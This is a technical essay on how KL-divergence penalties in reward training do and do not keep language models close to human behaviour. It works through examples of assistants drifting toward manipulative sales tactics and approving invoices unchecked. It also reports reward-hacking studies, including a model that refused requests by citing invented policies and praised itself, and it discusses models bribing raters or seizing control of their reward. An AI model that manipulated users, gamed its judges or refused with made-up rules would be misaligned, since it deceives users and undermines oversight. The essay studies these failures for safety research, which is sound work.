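Occupancy distance is harder to compute than action distance. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate it with a second network trained to distinguish the tuned policy's situations from the anchor's. That network learns from samples, so it gets few, if any, examples of events that almost never occur under either. Kwa and colleagues point out that changing what KL compares does not remove its weakness to heavy tails, which is a reason to combine occupancy with χ² or another steep measure.

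The comparison also depends on what the designers count as part of a situation. If the debt-collection system tracks only how much each person still owes, a debtor who paid after a polite reminder and one who paid out of fear are in the same state.

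## How reward changes the purposes behind human-like acts

People use much the same sentences to inform, comfort, sell and deceive. A model that imitates people learns all of these uses in roughly the proportions found in human writing, and reward training then changes those proportions. Most of the system's output can then resemble the writing of a manipulative minority, even if it writes only things that people do write. This shift requires little divergence from the original model because manipulation is not rare in human writing.

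### Reward as evidence

Korbak and colleagues read the exact solution for the penalized objective as an instance of Bayes's rule. Bayesian inference starts from a prior probability for each hypothesis, multiplies it by how well the hypothesis fits the evidence, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Here the hypotheses are the possible responses, the prior is β, and the factor for the evidence is exp(reward/λ). The result, called the posterior, is the best tuned policy. For any two responses a and b,

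π(a)/π(b) = [β(a)/β(b)] · exp([reward(a) − reward(b)]/λ).

Halving λ squares the second factor, which amounts to counting the same evidence twice.

Training under the penalty is then a way of approaching the posterior. Write π* for the posterior, so that β(a) · exp(reward(a)/λ) = Z · π*(a). Substituting this into the objective gives

expected reward − λ · KL(π‖β) = λ · ln Z − λ · KL(π‖π*).

The term λ · ln Z does not depend on π, so the only way to raise the objective is to move π closer to π*. Korbak and colleagues use this to distinguish choosing a bad target posterior from failing to reach the target. Better optimization helps only with the second problem, and if the target posterior is full of manipulation, it makes the trained model more manipulative.

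"Evidence" is a slightly misleading word here, since nobody has learned anything new about the demonstrators. The update would be correct if someone had learned that the response came from a process that favors high reward. In practice, that reward reflects the tastes of a particular group of raters. Korbak and colleagues note that in two early projects the researchers agreed with their hired raters on only 77% and 63% of comparisons. The formula has no term for doubt about the ratings, so every score counts at the full strength of 1/λ.

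A proxy reward is the true value plus some error, so the factor for the evidence splits in two:

exp(proxy/λ) = exp(true value/λ) · exp(error/λ).

Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the harm from using a proxy depends on the second of these factors. Both factors contain the same λ, so a stronger penalty discounts the raters' mistakes and their good judgments at the same rate. It can affect the two differently only where the mistakes favor text that is improbable under β.

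### A mixture of clerks

Suppose a hotel chain trains a booking assistant on messages from its human clerks, who are candid in 95% of the messages and manipulate the customer in the other 5%, for instance by falsely claiming that the last rooms are selling fast. The chain then rewards the assistant for bookings, which turns out to give manipulative messages a reward of 1 and candid ones a reward of 0.

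The odds of manipulation start at 1 to 19. With λ = 1, the reward multiplies these odds by e, making them 2.72 to 19, and the manipulators' share rises from 5% to 12.5%. With λ = 0.25, the reward multiplies the starting odds by e⁴, or 54.6, and the share rises to 74%. The KL divergence from the human model is then 1.66 nats per message.

Every message is still one that a clerk might have sent. If all manipulative messages earn the same reward, the assistant's manipulative messages have the same distribution as the manipulative clerks' messages, with the same phrases in the same proportions, and its candid messages likewise match the candid clerks'. In that case, only the ratio of manipulative to candid messages has changed.

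The change can also go the other way. The table compares what happens if manipulation earns the reward with what happens if candor does.

| Penalty weight λ | Manipulators' share if manipulation earns 1 | KL(π‖β) in nats | Manipulators' share if candor earns 1 | KL(π‖β) in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no reward training | 5% | 0 | 5% | 0 |
| 1 | 12.5% | 0.04 | 1.9% | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 28% | 0.28 | 0.7% | 0.03 |
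| 0.25 | 74% | 1.66 | 0.1% | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 2.99 | 0.0002% | 0.05 |

Nearly eliminating manipulation with a good reward takes less divergence than making it dominant with a bad one. An engineer who knew only that the assistant had stayed within 2 nats of the clerks could not tell whether manipulation had nearly disappeared or become dominant.

Some manipulation remains even under the good reward. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) makes the general point that if the anchor sometimes produces bad outputs, the optimal penalized policy does too, and any policy with fewer of them must score lower on the penalized objective. Korbak and colleagues describe an alternative target that sets the probability of unacceptable outputs to zero and rescales β's probabilities for the rest. Removing the manipulative 5% this way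 would give a KL divergence from β of ln(1/0.95), or 0.05 nats, but it requires a filter that recognizes manipulation, which is hard to write.

### Rewarding words instead of purposes

Real rewards attach to what the clerk writes or to what the customer does next. They can still shift the mixture of purposes, because people with different purposes choose different words. If a group of speakers has share w of the original mixture, its new share is proportional to

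w · (the group's average of exp(reward/λ)).

Suppose the sentence "there are only two rooms left" earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0, with λ = 0.25. When the hotel has plenty of rooms, candid clerks never write the sentence and half of the manipulators do. It appears in 2.5% of the clerks' messages and 58% of the assistant's, and the manipulators' share of the mixture rises from 5% to 59%. When there really are only two rooms left, half of each group writes the sentence. The assistant then writes it 98% of the time, but the manipulators' share stays at 5% because both groups were equally likely to write it.

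Reward changes which messages appear and why, but not what a particular message would indicate about a human writer. If a tenth of the people who would send a certain message are manipulators, that is still true after training. When the hotel had two rooms left, candid clerks mentioned the shortage because customers would want to know. The assistant mentions it almost every time because doing so sells rooms. If customers stopped responding to the sentence, further training would remove its advantage, even though they would want the information as much as before. So the link between an act and its original purpose can weaken even when the mixture of speakers stays the same and every word is true. The calculation does not depend on whether the assistant has purposes of its own.

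Some training methods periodically reset the anchor to the current model. Ackermann and colleagues show that several rounds of this, each carried to its optimum, lead to the same policy as a single round with λ divided by the number of rounds. In Bayesian terms, each round counts the same evidence again. Four rounds at λ = 1 would raise the share of manipulators in the hotel example from 5% to 12.5%, 28%, 51% and then 74%. Each round would move the assistant at most 0.13 nats from where that round began, so a developer who measured drift only from the latest anchor would see only a small change each time.

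Actual training does not reach these optima, and resets can help. In Ackermann and colleagues' summarization test with a 1-billion-parameter model, a larger reward model scored the trained model's summary above a reference summary 78% of the time with resets and 62% with a fixed anchor. Weakening the fixed penalty did not produce the same gain. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to the path training took with resets, which led to regions where the reward was more accurate.

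### What varying the penalty does in practice

In the classic experiment, a 2020 study of summarization, Nisan Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained models with penalties of different strengths and asked people to compare the summaries. As the penalty weakened, the reward model's scores kept rising, but human preference rose and then fell. Zack Davis, in the dialogue *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, mentions some of the over-optimized summaries, which were full of tripled question marks and the phrase "pls halp".

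Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied the same pattern with a "gold-standard" reward model in place of human raters. The gold model labeled the data for training proxy reward models, and its own scores served as the true reward. The true reward followed a regular curve. With d for the square root of KL(π‖β), and a and b for constants fitted to the data, the gain was

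d · (a − b · ln d).

The gain peaks where ln d = a/b − 1. On this curve, the policy falls back to its starting quality when the KL reaches about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

Gao and colleagues also tested whether the penalty improved the true score at a given divergence. Policies trained with the penalty had higher proxy scores than those trained without it, but their true scores were not measurably better. In that setup, the penalty worked much like stopping training earlier, as one would expect if the penalty weakens good and bad evidence together.

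*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same shape for methods that train directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. GPT-4 judged quality. Gao and colleagues' curve fitted the results well, with half the error of a quadratic. Models with smaller KL budgets relied more on simple features such as the length of the answer. A tight budget may therefore favor easy habits that impress the raters over improvements that are harder to learn.

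More recent experiments had similar results. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter chat model to score well with a 14-billion-parameter judge, which had been trained on ratings from a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b. They then scored the chat model's responses with gpt-oss-120b. They found similar reward hacking with no penalty and with penalty weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Reward hacking is their term for when the chat model's score from the training judge rises while its score from the larger model falls.

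A stronger penalty might have worked, since a large enough λ keeps any policy at β. Even the strongest weight in the sweep was lenient. Liu and colleagues' training method measures each response's reward in standard deviations from the average for a group of responses to the same prompt. At a weight of 0.1, a reward one standard deviation above average offsets roughly 10 nats of divergence, enough to make a one-in-22,000 response certain. The result is good evidence that weights in the usual range offer little protection against a flawed judge.

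In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained on mathematics problems with a deliberate loophole, using a KL penalty weight of 0.001. Ordinary reinforcement learning reached a proxy reward of about 0.9 within 50 steps. The true reward, which they measured with the loophole closed, peaked at 0.505, then fell to 0.19 after one pass through the data and to zero after two. At that weight, a divergence of 1,000 nats cancels only one unit of reward, so the penalty hardly counted. Their method kept the true reward above 0.5 with the same KL weight by restricting updates to directions learned from a small amount of clean training.

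*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested a range of penalty weights and also found that higher weights kept the model closer to its starting point but reduced exploration. It attributes this to the penalty controlling how far a policy moves but not in which direction.

### Where the penalty helped

Ackermann and colleagues found clear benefits in some settings and a clear loss in another. They tried several penalty strengths for each model and kept the best. The first three rows below give the percentage of answers that another language model preferred to a reference answer, and the rest give accuracy on school mathematics problems.

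| Task and source of reward | Parameters | Before reward training | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions, learned reward model | 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% |
| Following instructions, learned reward model | 1.5 billion | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% |
| Following instructions, learned reward model | 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% |
| Mathematics, language-model judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
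| Mathematics, language-model judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Mathematics, rule-based check | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| Mathematics, rule-based check | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |

The penalty made the largest difference for the 1.5-billion-parameter model with a language-model judge. Reward training without a penalty nearly destroyed the model's ability to solve the problems, while training with one raised its accuracy well above where it began. Ackermann and colleagues saw unpenalized models fool the judge with excessive brackets and invented HTML tags. Such text is very improbable under β, so even a moderate penalty strongly discourages it. Deng and colleagues' loophole was in the problem itself, and people often take an easy route to an answer. The oddness of the exploit probably explains part of why the studies' results differ, though neither study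 measured how probable its exploits were under β.

The two studies also compared different things. Gao and colleagues compared policies at the same divergence and found no advantage for the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues compared the models that training actually produced, where a penalty can help just by keeping a run from going too far. That may not fully explain their result, because they stopped the instruction-following runs early with or without a penalty, and the penalized models still did better. But the largest gain on instruction following came from a single run of the 3-billion-parameter model, and results from one tuned penalty per model are weak evidence against Gao and colleagues' finding.

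The rule-based rows fit the argument that a penalty is unnecessary when a program can check the answer. In those rows, the penalty mostly slowed the learning of correct mathematics, by 8 percentage points for the smaller model and hardly at all for the larger one.

### Would bribing a rater cost too much?

Davis's dialogue between the hopeful Simplicia and the pessimistic Doomimir is mostly about whether an imitation of nice people is itself nice. The argument continued in the comments, where it turned to KL divergence. Simplicia, still written by Davis, concedes there that training on human ratings will produce some flattery. She finds this much less frightening than a model that threatens or bribes its raters, which would need a large KL divergence from the original policy.

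A commenter took over the part of Doomimir to reply, warning that the views were not necessarily their own. This Doomimir accepts that KL divergence is a precise idea, but objects that Simplicia derives none of her argument from it. He adds that a model trained on the internet has learned how people exploit one another's predictable mistakes, so starting from it should make exploitation easier. He treats threats and bribes as placeholders for subtler methods that work better.

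Simplicia is right that bribery incurs a larger penalty than flattery. Suppose that one human message in five to an evaluator contains flattery and one in a million contains a bribe. A policy that always flatters then diverges from the human model by 1.6 nats, and one that always bribes diverges by 13.8. In the optimal policy, bribery becomes more common than flattery only if it earns at least 12.2 · λ more reward. At λ = 0.1 this threshold is 1.2 units, a serious obstacle if rewards run from 0 to 1. At λ = 0.001 it is 0.012 units, so the penalty would hardly discourage a bribe that worked.

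β also protects against bribes in a way that neither character mentions. Reinforcement learning strengthens only what the model actually tries. A run that samples 100,000 responses has about a 10% chance of including even one of these one-in-a-million bribes, so training may never discover that bribery pays. This protection would remain if the engineers removed the penalty. It is weaker if training can reach bribery by small steps, each of which earns a little more than the last, and it does nothing against flattery, which the model tries constantly.

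A KL bound limits how often a rare act can occur, so Doomimir goes too far if he means that nothing useful follows from one. But the formulas support him on common behavior. To keep the hotel's manipulators from rising above 10%, the chain would need a budget of 0.02 nats per message, which would also block most useful changes of style, as with the chemical-plant report.

The two also disagree about why models trained on ratings don't bribe anyone. Doomimir says bribes wouldn't work because raters know that a chatbot is unlikely to pay. The commenter recalls a Boy Scout exercise in which people tried to talk a partner into opening a closed fist. Threats and empty promises failed. One person succeeded by handing over a real dollar, and another by tricking the partner into thinking the exercise was over. If a bribe earns no extra reward, the optimal policy gains nothing by using it at any λ,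 so the absence of bribes is weak evidence that the penalty prevents them. Training without a penalty would be a better test, provided that the model tried some bribes during training.

Simplicia's best evidence is the experiment by Stiennon and colleagues, in which summaries improved when the policy moved a little way from the original and got worse when it moved further. Doomimir objects that the experiment also used human ratings to measure quality, so it could detect summaries that fooled the reward model but not summaries that fooled people. His examples of what could fool people include detailed citations that nobody checks and falsehoods that the raters believe. The objection is sound. If the hotel chain judged its assistant by bookings alone, measured quality would keep rising as manipulation spread.

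Another experiment by Liu and colleagues comes close to this situation, with models as the raters. When the training judge reasoned at length before scoring, the policy's score from gpt-oss-120b rose during training instead of falling, slowly at first and then sharply after 700 to 1,000 steps. In all 100 outputs that the researchers read from the 8-billion-parameter model, it refused the request, cited an invented policy that forbade exactly what the user had asked for, and praised its own refusal. The same model beat the reference model in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons on a public benchmark judged by GPT-4.1.

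Liu and colleagues ran this experiment without a KL penalty, so it doesn't show how much divergence from the original chat model the trick requires. The original model would surely rarely produce a whole answer like this, even though hiding behind an invented rule is a familiar human tactic. Doomimir recommends judging such systems by a more reliable standard than the ratings used in training. In this experiment, the final judge was a much larger model than the training judge and was told to look for answers crafted to win a high score, but it still gave these refusals top marks.

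## When the imitation model is unsure what people would do

Most of the calculations so far assumed that β's probabilities accurately describe what people would do. Cohen and colleagues argue that this assumption fails, and the safeguard is weakest, in situations that the demonstrators never faced. A careful predictor assigns some probability to many actions that people would never take, because it has no evidence against them. Reward training can then make those actions the system's normal behavior.

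### Close to the model, infinitely far from people

KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, the rule that two towns each within a mile of a third are within two miles of each other. Cohen and colleagues prove this with coin flips. Heads stands for an act that no demonstrator commits, so the demonstrators' coin never lands heads, while β and π share a coin that lands heads with probability ε/2, for small ε. Then KL(π‖β) is zero, and KL(demonstrators‖β) is ln[1/(1 − ε/2)], which is less than ε. But KL(π‖demonstrators) is infinite, because π sometimes does something that the demonstrators never do.

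Since π and β are identical here, keeping π near β cannot close the gap.

### How a new situation makes strange behavior cheap

Suppose that a company trains a payments assistant on ten years of its clerks' work, then rewards it for the number of invoices it clears. One day the first invoice in a new currency arrives. Two models of the clerks fit the record equally well. In the plain model, clerks always approve 1% of invoices without checking them. In the switching model, they do the same until an invoice in a new currency arrives, then approve everything unchecked. No earlier record can distinguish the two models, so β can give the plain one more weight, say 1,024 times as much, only because it is simpler.

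β therefore gives the switching model a weight of 1 in 1,025. If π now approves every invoice unchecked, the first approval adds 4.5 nats to the divergence, the second 2.3, the third 0.1 and the rest almost nothing. The total never exceeds 6.9 nats, even over a million invoices. If β had contained only the plain model, each approval would have added 4.6 nats, or about 4,600 for the first thousand.

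The totals differ so much because β treats the assistant's actions as if clerks had taken them. After three unchecked approvals in a row, the switching model fits the history far better than the plain one, so β predicts more unchecked approvals. Without reward training, β would rarely begin such a run. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) argues that pure imitation of people is unlikely to cause human extinction. The danger comes from training that searches for such runs because they increase the reward.

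### The theorem

Cohen and colleagues prove a general version for an idealized predictor called Solomonoff induction, which uses every computable model of the data. Each model starts with a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length in bits of the program that computes it, so simpler models start with more weight. Bayes's rule updates the weights as data come in, and β's prediction is the weighted average of the models' predictions.

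The theorem concerns the moment when something simple happens for the first time. From then on, some policy can earn nearly the highest possible reward while its total divergence from β stays below a fixed limit. Write K(x) for the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies x. Then

KL(π‖β) < [d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v · h)] · ln 2 nats.

Here U is the rule that scores a history, E is the new event, v is any target below the best achievable expected score, and h is the probability that the predictor gave to everything that has happened so far. The constant d covers the code for a search, Bayes's rule and a few conditional statements. (The published theorem divides by log 2, which gives a looser limit than the proof supports.)

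The proof takes any model of the demonstrators and adds an instruction to it: once E has happened, search for a policy that scores above v and follow it. The longer program is also a possible model of the demonstrators, so the predictor's collection already includes it. The instruction adds at most Δ bits, where Δ is the sum in square brackets, so the longer program's starting weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's. Because E has never happened before, the two programs have made identical predictions about every recorded action, and the ratio of their weights has not changed. The same is true of every model in the collection. Therefore, models with at least a 2^(−Δ) share of β's total weight predict reward-seeking from now on. If π does what those models predict, its divergence from β is at most Δ bits, however long it continues.

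The added instruction is short because it doesn't list any actions. "Do whatever scores highest" takes the same few lines of code whether the highest score requires clearing invoices or disabling the audit system. The limit doesn't depend on the length of the human record or the demonstrators' character. π can also copy β exactly until a suitable event occurs and then use its whole budget.

Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that could get the maximum reward forever by taking control of the process that assigns its reward. They assume that only unsafe strategies come close to that reward and that the agent is clever enough to find them. On those assumptions, a KL budget prevents disaster only if it is fairly tight over the agent's whole lifetime. This is true even if none of the people β imitates would ever use such a strategy.

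They give no figure for the limit. If the added instruction took 500 bits, the limit would be 347 nats, which is a lot for one conversation. Over a million actions, however, it averages 0.0003 nats per action, so a designer who allowed that seemingly negligible drift at each step would have allowed the switch.

The argument is less certain for real predictors than for the ideal one. A program that searches through all possible policies is short, but running it would take impossibly long. A language model can assign probability only to behavior it can compute, so a real β may give expert reward-seeking much less probability than the theorem requires, at least until it can plan well itself. Cohen and colleagues cite the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever's argument that neural networks generalize well because they approximate the preference for short programs, but they treat this as a hypothesis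 to test.

### Why more data helps so slowly

A longer record weakens the argument only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened before. Much of what happens in a baby's second month is simple and new to the baby, while an adult may need a long sentence to describe anything that happened to them for the first time in the past month. One might hope that with enough data, only very complicated events would be unprecedented, and that the switch would then incur a large penalty.

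Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't happened yet grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, so more slowly than the logarithm of the record's length, or the logarithm of that logarithm. The proof uses the event "the step counter reads T", which first happens at step T and is about as complex as the number T. However long the record is, some larger number has a very short description, so there is always a simple event still to come.

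After a million steps, for instance, the counter has not reached 2^20, and after a trillion it has not reached 2^40. Writing 40 instead of 20 takes about one more bit, so switching takes only about 0.7 nats more after a record a million times longer. The clerks did not change their behavior at earlier powers of two, but a model in which they switch at 2^40 also predicted that.

The proposition puts no limit on how long the agent must wait for its simple event, and a system that runs only briefly might not encounter one. Cohen and colleagues reply that developers of self-driving cars have enormous datasets and still run into unprecedented road conditions all the time.

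Changing the measure of distance can make the problem worse. The *total variation distance* between two policies is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any set of outcomes. If designers limit it to 0.05, π can take any action in 5% of episodes, including one to which β assigns zero probability. Cohen and colleagues prove that a policy maximizing reward under such a limit raises the probability only of reward-maximizing actions, even when β is a perfect copy of the demonstrators. A KL limit would at least rule out actions to which β assigns zero probability, but a β that allows for uncertainty assigns zero probability to almost no actions.

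### A teacher who says nothing

To test whether a real language model has the same weakness, Cohen and colleagues used the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, an open model trained only to predict text. They had Mixtral write a conversation between a teacher and a student, then trained the teacher's side by reinforcement learning. After each student reply, the teacher received a reward between 0 and 1 based on how positive a small sentiment classifier scored the reply. The original Mixtral kept writing the student's lines and also served as the anchor. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens.

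They first tried the usual fixed penalty per token. Once the teacher found a high-reward strategy, the penalty became too small to matter, and when they raised it enough to prevent this, the teacher learned nothing. They therefore designed a policy network that could not exceed a set KL budget for the whole conversation, and gradually raised the budget during training to 10 or 20 nats. They ran three experiments with 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because its teacher earned much less reward than the others.

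With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and silence on both sides fits many exchanges into 256 tokens. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so staying silent added little, as in the invoice example. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more exchanges and also added to the divergence only once. Ten nats were too few for the teacher to change the spacing or reliably keep both sides silent, but it used nearly all of them to move towards silence.

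Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it chose the first policy in each pair.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 10-nat teacher against original Mixtral | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20-nat teacher against original Mixtral | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 20-nat teacher against 10-nat teacher | 17.7% | 14.3% |

The researchers then doubled the conversations to 512 tokens and continued training with the same total budgets, which halved the average divergence allowed per token. Still, the share of empty replies stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20, because more of each conversation came after the switch. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should track total divergence rather than the average per token.

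They also use the result to estimate the gap between Mixtral and people. A divergence of 10 nats can make a one-in-22,000 event certain, but they doubt that human teachers respond to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with repeated silence even that often. If they are right, the 10-nat teacher was within 10 nats of Mixtral but more than 10 nats from the people Mixtral imitates. They are guessing about the training data, which nobody checked. Web text includes broken transcripts and worksheets with blank lines for a speaker's words, and Mixtral may have learned about silent teachers from those.

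The experiment supports only part of the theory. A real β gave substantial probability to a simple pattern that people rarely follow, and reward training led the teacher to exploit it. The experiment does not show that reward-seeking is itself simple enough for β to give it substantial probability. Silence is a simple behavior that happened to score well, and the teacher did not reach it by following a model of people as reward-seekers. Cohen and colleagues say that both Mixtral and their training were too weak to produce the failure the theorem describes. A student would probably find the silence condescending, but the outcome was far from catastrophic.

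### An anchor that asks for help

The proposed fix keeps the KL budget but replaces the imitation model with a *pessimistic* one, which deliberately underestimates how likely people are to do each thing. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes this design.

The imitator ranks its models of the demonstrators by their current weight. It keeps a model as plausible if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model assigns to it. When the plausible models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a demonstrator what to do.

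With α at one in ten thousand, both models of the clerks count as plausible when the new currency appears. One model assigns a 1% probability to approving the invoice unchecked and 99% to checking it. The other, the switching model, assigns 100% and zero. The imitator uses the lower probability for each action, so it approves the invoice unchecked with 1% probability, never checks it itself, and asks a clerk with the remaining 99%. If the clerk checks the invoice, this refutes the switching model, and the imitator goes back to checking invoices itself.

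Used as an anchor, this imitator removes the discount on strange behavior. Each unchecked approval again adds 4.6 nats, because the plain model's 1% is the minimum. More generally, if the correct model of the demonstrators is among the plausible ones, the pessimistic anchor never gives an action more probability than the demonstrators do. Writing β_α for this anchor, Cohen and colleagues conclude that

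KL(π‖β_α) ≥ KL(π‖demonstrators).

Any policy that stays within a budget measured from the anchor therefore also stays within the same budget measured from people. If people never do something, the anchor gives it zero probability, so π can never do it.

The correct model remains among the plausible ones forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its starting weight. If w is one in a million, setting α to one in a billion makes that probability at least 99.9%. But designers rarely know w, and the guarantee fails if the correct model was never in the collection. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda acknowledge that real models of people will always be somewhat wrong, and leave that case to later work.

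A pessimistic anchor can also leave the tuned policy with no allowed action. If every action has zero probability under at least one plausible model, the anchor assigns zero to all of them. Cohen and colleagues therefore let the tuned policy decline to act, ideally with a person ready to step in. They suggest that scoring an interrupted task as zero would encourage the policy to act whenever the budget allows.

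### How many questions

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the imitator asks less and less often. If q is the chance of asking at a given step, the expected sum of q³ over all time is at most

(number of actions) · α^(−3) · (24/w + 12).

The sum is finite, so q must fall towards zero, though the total number of questions may have no limit. For two actions and the values of α and w above, the bound is about 5 × 10^34, which is too large to help with planning staffing. Since α must be smaller than w, the bound grows at least as fast as the fourth power of 1/w. They call this disappointing and don't know whether it can be improved.

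Their toy example needed far fewer questions. A travel agent recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, choosing four yes-or-no features for each recommendation according to the client's tastes. The imitator starts with about half a million models of the agent and an α of 10^(−14). A client quits if the recommendations make it at least a hundred times more likely that someone has their tastes wrong. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked about 487 questions per run, or for roughly 4% of the recommendations, and no client quit. But the collection was designed to include the correct model, and every model had the same simple form.

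In the online discussion *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, where Cohen announced the imitator, a commenter described a case in which the imitator must ask many questions. There are N equally plausible models of a person, only one of them correct, and N dangerous decisions. At one decision, which nobody can identify in advance, all the wrong models predict the same catastrophic action. At each of the others, one wrong model disagrees with the rest, which are right. Since one model disagrees with all the others at every decision, the imitator cannot tell the decisions apart, and always siding with the majority would eventually be disastrous. It therefore has to ask every time, so the number of questions grows in proportion to 1/w. The commenter thought w was probably below 2^(−10^14) for a realistic model of a human being.

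Cohen agreed that his method could do no better in that case, but thought the case was a preposterous picture of the world. Most wrong models would fail to predict ordinary observations, so each early observation might eliminate half of them, and w would soon be much larger. The outcome ultimately depends on how the correct model's weight compares with the weight of models that predict people's behavior well until a moment when an error would be disastrous.

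Another commenter sketched a rule that asks fewer questions when people behave deterministically. Let ε be the largest initial weight that such treacherous models could have, and δ the smallest that the correct model could have. The system acts when the models predicting one action outweigh those predicting the other by more than ε, or when no models predict the other. Otherwise, it asks. The number of questions is then roughly ln(1/ε) + ε/δ. Someone replied that the calculation was right but that ε/δ might be 2^100 or more. The dispute therefore depended on how many simple, treacherous models of people there are, which nobody knows how to count.

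### Versions that a computer could run

Nobody can compute the pessimistic imitator over all programs, and Cohen and colleagues call a practical approximation an open problem. An obvious substitute is to train several imitation models and take the minimum over them. Cohen and colleagues think this may be a step in the right direction. But where a catastrophe is possible, they are reluctant to endorse it without a strong argument that the models cover every relevant interpretation of the evidence. Five networks trained on the same data might all miss the same possibility.

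*Consensus sampling* applies a similar principle to models that already exist. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, assume that at least s of k models are safe, without knowing which. Their algorithm draws a response from a randomly chosen model and finds the probability each model assigns to that response. It accepts the response with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these probabilities divided by the average of all k. After R failed attempts, it declines to answer. Under any definition of harm, the chance of a harmful response is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models.

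One test of consensus sampling used three sources of images, one of which secretly encoded a credit card number in each picture. Choosing a source at random would give a tainted image a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned a tainted image over 30 prompts, and the share of prompts on which it declined to return any image fell from 37% with one attempt to zero with four. The test was small, and the tainted source was easy to screen out because it always produced one particular image to which the other sources assigned very low probability.

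Long text is much harder, because even harmless language models spread their probability over different wordings. Kalai and colleagues warn that the overlap between models may shrink exponentially with the length of the response. A pessimistic imitator that works token by token has the same problem. If its plausible models leave 1% of the probability unassigned at each token, it has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of finishing a 1,000-token answer without asking for help. The method suits choices with few options, such as whether to approve a payment, much better than essays. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) modifies consensus sampling so that it always answers. When the algorithm accepts no response, it returns one of the rejected ones that came closest to acceptance. This is more convenient, but it removes the ability to stop, which was the purpose of the pessimistic anchor.

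Another approach is to recognize unfamiliar situations directly. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, study an agent that asks a mentor what to do when its situation is too far from any it has seen. They assume a measure of similarity between situations, and that what the agent learns in one situation carries over to similar ones. They prove that the agent's average shortfall from the mentor's reward and its rate of asking both fall towards zero, even when some mistakes are permanent. This approach avoids computing weights for every possible model. But the guarantee weakens quickly as the number of features describing a situation grows, and someone has to supply the measure of similarity. Most measures would rate an invoice in a new currency as similar to any other invoice, so the agent might not ask for help with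 it.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) uses the predictor's uncertainty as a safeguard. Its agent maximizes reward and isn't anchored to a model of human behavior. The true rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's model of the world allows for a terrible reward of −L. After long experience of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from anything new. When a simple unprecedented event occurs, the predictor assigns some probability p to the reward being −L from then on, for the same reason that β assigned some probability to a change in the clerks' behavior. The agent's expected reward is then at most 1 − (L + 1)p. A trusted mentor takes over whenever the expected reward falls to −1 or below. If L is a million, a p of about two in a million is enough for that to happen.

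They prove that if L is large enough, the agent never causes a given simple event unless a mentor has caused it before. The required L doubles with every extra bit needed to describe the event. The agent also learns to do about as well as its best mentor while handing over control less and less often. But this design is not computable either, and it prevents new good events as well as bad ones, including achievements beyond the mentors' ability. Ebtekar and Cohen add that the agent might build a successor without these limits, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

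Cohen and colleagues express each kind of anchor as an instruction. Staying close to an ordinary imitation model means "don't do anything that you *know* I would never do", while staying close to a pessimistic one means "don't do anything I *might* never do". An ordinary anchor excludes only what β is sure people never do, so it allows some things that people never do. The pessimistic anchor excludes everything people never do, provided that the correct model is among its plausible ones, but it also excludes ordinary conduct until someone confirms it. For example, when the first invoice in the new currency arrived, the pessimistic anchor gave zero probability to checking the invoice.

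## Errors and habits that demonstrators pass on

Anchoring to a pessimistic model of human behavior can rule out actions people never take, but it doesn't help with actions they take and regret. A perfect model of the demonstrators would make their mistakes as often as they do, and penalizing departures from that model makes those mistakes harder to train away.

Some human errors are random slips, such as making a typing error or overlooking an attack on your queen in chess. Slips differ from person to person, and nearly everyone would correct their own if someone pointed them out. Shared errors, such as the common belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, are harder to notice because most people make them without knowing they are errors. People also do things they condemn, such as padding an expenses claim or speeding past a school, knowing at the time that they shouldn't. A model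 that copies any of these, even exactly, fails to preserve values in the endorsement sense.

### What it costs to correct a common mistake

Suppose an insurer trains an assistant on calls in which human agents forgot, 90% of the time, to ask about existing illnesses. Reward training teaches the assistant to ask, and it now forgets only 10% of the time. The divergence per call is

0.1 · ln(0.1/0.9) + 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.1) = 1.76 nats,

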